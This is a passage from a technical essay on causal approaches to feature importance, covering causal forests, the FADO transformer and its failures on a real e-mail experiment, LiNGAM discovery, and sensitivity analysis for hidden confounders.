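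One of their simulations had 3,000 cases and eight features, including one (x₅) that had no effect on anything but was strongly correlated with x₁:

| Feature | Role | True importance | Bénard and Josse | Split count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Modifies the effect and is a confounder | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| x₂ | Modifies the effect | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| x₃ | Affects only the outcome | 0 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
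| x₄ | Affects only the outcome | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| x₅ | Correlated with x₁ | 0 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

The split count ranked the most important feature no higher than three features that should have scored zero. The retrained forests ranked the features correctly, although x₃ and x₄ kept small positive scores because the ordinary forest had not fully learned their complicated effect on the outcome. With only 500 cases, the new method also gave irrelevant features high scores.

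Like refit importance, the measure gives low scores to features that overlap. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assigned 13,198 Americans a question about spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", and the wording strongly affected how many answered that the government spends too much. Political views had an importance of 0.18 and party affiliation 0.09, but removing both together gave 0.51. Bénard and Josse recommend scoring correlated features as a group.

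They also analysed 1,566 smokers to see how the effect of quitting on weight gain varies. Starting weight had an importance of 0.52, compared with 0.09 for years of smoking. Leaving starting weight out of the forest therefore removes about half of the variation in the estimated effect. This importance does not mean that starting weight caused half of the weight gain. It also doesn't show that losing weight before quitting would change the effect of quitting, because the treatment in this analysis was quitting, not starting weight.

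### A causal ranking of every feature

Readers of importance rankings usually want to compare many features, while these methods estimate the effect of one treatment at a time. One option is to build the ranking from a causal graph. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, measure how much the outcome would vary if a variable's own source of randomness took a new value and everything else about the case stayed the same. The idea comes from genetics, where one can compare a person with an imagined twin who has different genes but the same environment. In the example with Z, redrawing Z, the confounder, accounts for 90% of the variance of Y, and redrawing V accounts for 10%. Z's share includes its influence through D, and calculating the shares requires knowing that Z affects D and not the reverse. In general, the data and the graph determine only a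 range for each share unless the analyst makes a further assumption.

In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) try to estimate effects without a causal graph. FADO is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. It takes in a whole data table and outputs an estimated effect for every feature. Each effect is the change in the average outcome, measured in standard deviations of the outcome, when an intervention moves the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above.

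The network was trained on simulated causal systems of eleven kinds, including some with linear relationships, curved relationships or hidden common causes. Each of the 150,000 training steps used eight new systems, about 1.2 million in total, with a table of cases drawn from each. The true effects of interventions could be calculated from the systems' equations, and the network learned to predict these effects from the tables alone.

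Flaxman and colleagues then compared several methods on 500 new systems of each type, with five features and 512 cases per system. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the true effects:

| Method | Linear, non-normal noise | Linear, normal noise | Polynomial | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
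| Correlation with the outcome | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Double machine learning, per feature | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Causal forest, per feature | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| LiNGAM | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| FADO | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Permutation importance and SHAP did worse than plain correlation. One likely reason is that many features in these systems affect the outcome through other features, and correlation includes these indirect effects.

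FADO had an advantage in this comparison because the test systems came from the same families as its training data. Its success shows that a network can learn the task when its training simulations resemble the system being studied, but a real dataset may come from a system unlike any of those simulations.

### Why the per-feature test is hard

Double machine learning is designed to estimate causal effects, but it did no better than SHAP in the benchmark. The method depends on choosing suitable controls for a particular treatment, whereas the benchmark used each feature as the treatment in turn, with no causal knowledge about the others. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that when they tested two neural-network methods in a similar way, the controls included effects of the treatment, which those methods do not allow. The same problem probably explains the low scores of double machine learning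 and causal forests. Causal forests gave almost the same results as a linear regression on all the features.

In the example with Z, the residual method correctly gives 1 when D is the treatment and Z is the control. With Z as the treatment and D as the control, it gives 2, although Z's total effect is 3. Raising Z by 1 raises Y by 2 directly and by another 1 through D, and holding D fixed removes the indirect part. No choice of learner would help, because D is a mediator and doesn't belong among the controls. If the controls include an effect of the outcome, the error can be much larger.

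### Causal discovery as a rival

An analyst without a causal graph can try to learn one from the data with a causal discovery method, then calculate the effects from it. One such method, LiNGAM, had a perfect score in the first column of the table. It assumes linear effects, non-normal noise and no hidden common causes. Under these conditions, regressing an effect on its cause leaves residuals that are independent of the cause. Regressing the cause on the effect leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with the effect but still depend on it. This difference shows which variable is the cause. It disappears when the noise is normal, and LiNGAM's score then fell to 0.39. Four other discovery methods scored between 0.26 and 0.51 even in the first column.

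*Orthogonal Structure Search for Efficient Causal Discovery from Observational Data* (2019) combines the two approaches by building a discovery method on double machine learning.

FADO has the same problem with causal direction. Suppose that X and Y are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. The effect of X on FADO's scale is 1.2 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X, but the data look the same in both cases. A network trained on both kinds of system equally often would ideally output the average, 0.6, which is wrong either way, and more data would not improve it. The choice of simulated systems still contains the assumptions that an analyst would normally have to state.

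### Where FADO failed

Flaxman and colleagues also tested FADO on data from a real experiment, published by Kevin Hillstrom. A retailer had e-mailed randomly chosen customers about men's merchandise and recorded which customers visited its website. The researchers added several misleading columns, including a leak (the outcome plus noise), and gave the network no indication of which column was the treatment.

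| Column | Effect from the experiment or by design | FADO's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail (the treatment) | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| Leaked copy of the outcome | 0 | +1.03 |
| Column correlated with the treatment | 0 | +0.16 |
| Random noise (three columns) | 0 | −0.02 each |

FADO gave the largest effect to a leaked column that could not have affected anything, and it missed the e-mail's real effect. SHAP also ranked the leaked column first. In simple simulations, FADO had correctly given a score of zero to a variable caused by the outcome, but that success did not carry over to these data.

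The results were similar for a physical device, a tunnel with adjustable coloured lights and several sensors. The blue light had the largest true effect on the measured outcome, 1.70, but FADO estimated it at 0.66 and gave a higher estimate, 0.92, for an infrared sensor that has no effect on the outcome. Using the causal graph is clearly better when it is available. An adjustment based on the device's published graph gave 1.58 for the blue light and 0.03 for the sensor.

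FADO did better on 124 randomised trials without added columns, where its estimates for the treatment correlated at 0.85 with the trials' results. CausalPFN, a network designed for a single known treatment, reached 0.96. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features and for finding those with no effect, but say it does not estimate effect sizes accurately. Its uncertainty intervals are also too narrow. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 82% of the time in linear systems where the data determine the effects, and 39% of the time where they do not.

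### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is usually the weakest part of a causal estimate. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that data alone cannot refute the claim that omitted variables cause no bias. Sensitivity analysis therefore calculates how wrong the estimate could be if it omitted a confounder of a given strength.

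For a linear regression, the bias from an omitted variable depends on four quantities:

bias² = ρ² × R²_Y × [R²_D / (1 − R²_D)] × S²

R²_D is the share of the treatment's variance that the omitted variable explains, beyond what the recorded confounders explain. R²_Y is the same for the outcome, after also accounting for the treatment. S² is the outcome's remaining variance divided by the treatment's. ρ is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the two predictions. An analyst can set ρ² to 1, its maximum, as the worst case. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend this approach to effects estimated with machine learning, so the analyst only needs to judge how much the omitted variables could explain at most. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), which describes a use of the method at Booking.com, notes that the bias stays finite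 even if the omitted variable explains all of the outcome's remaining variance. But the bias grows without limit as R²_D approaches 1.

Suppose an analyst has data on D and Y from the earlier example but does not know about Z, and so estimates the effect as 2. Z explains half of the variance of D and all the variance in Y that D leaves unexplained, so R²_D = 0.5 and R²_Y = 1. S² and ρ² are both 1. The formula gives a bias of 1, which equals the difference between the estimate and the true effect.

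The analyst can't calculate this without Z, but can calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to reduce the estimated effect from 2 to zero. If it explained equal shares of the remaining variance in treatment and outcome, it would need to explain about 83% of each. This threshold is the robustness value, and the E-value is a similar measure for risk ratios. The estimate here is twice the true effect despite the high robustness value. A high value makes it less likely that the whole estimated effect is due to confounding, but a weaker confounder can still distort its size.

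Deciding which values are plausible takes knowledge of the subject, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes using such knowledge well as an open problem. It also notes that much work on sensitivity analysis concerns unmeasured confounding, although other biases can be just as serious. For instance, a sensitivity analysis of the kidney disease data that considered only unmeasured confounders would not reveal the bias from including only hospital patients.

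### Experiments

Randomly assigning the treatment removes the need to guess about confounders and makes the probability of treatment known. Forests are still useful in experiments, for example to find out who benefits most, as in the survey about welfare spending.

Scikit-learn's tutorial mentions instrumental variables as an alternative when an experiment is too expensive or unethical. An instrument is a variable that changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no unmeasured causes with the outcome. Economists have often used rainfall as an instrument. The method can work even with unmeasured confounders, but the analyst has to defend the assumptions about the instrument.

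An experiment can also check an observational analysis. The e-mail experiment showed that FADO's estimate for the treatment was wrong, which the observational data alone could not have shown. A company that has ranked twenty features probably can't run an experiment on each, but it could randomise one or two that it is able to change and compare the results with the observational estimates. If they disagree badly, the company has good reason to distrust the estimates for the other features too. Agreement is weaker evidence that the other estimates are right, because each feature can have its own unmeasured confounders.
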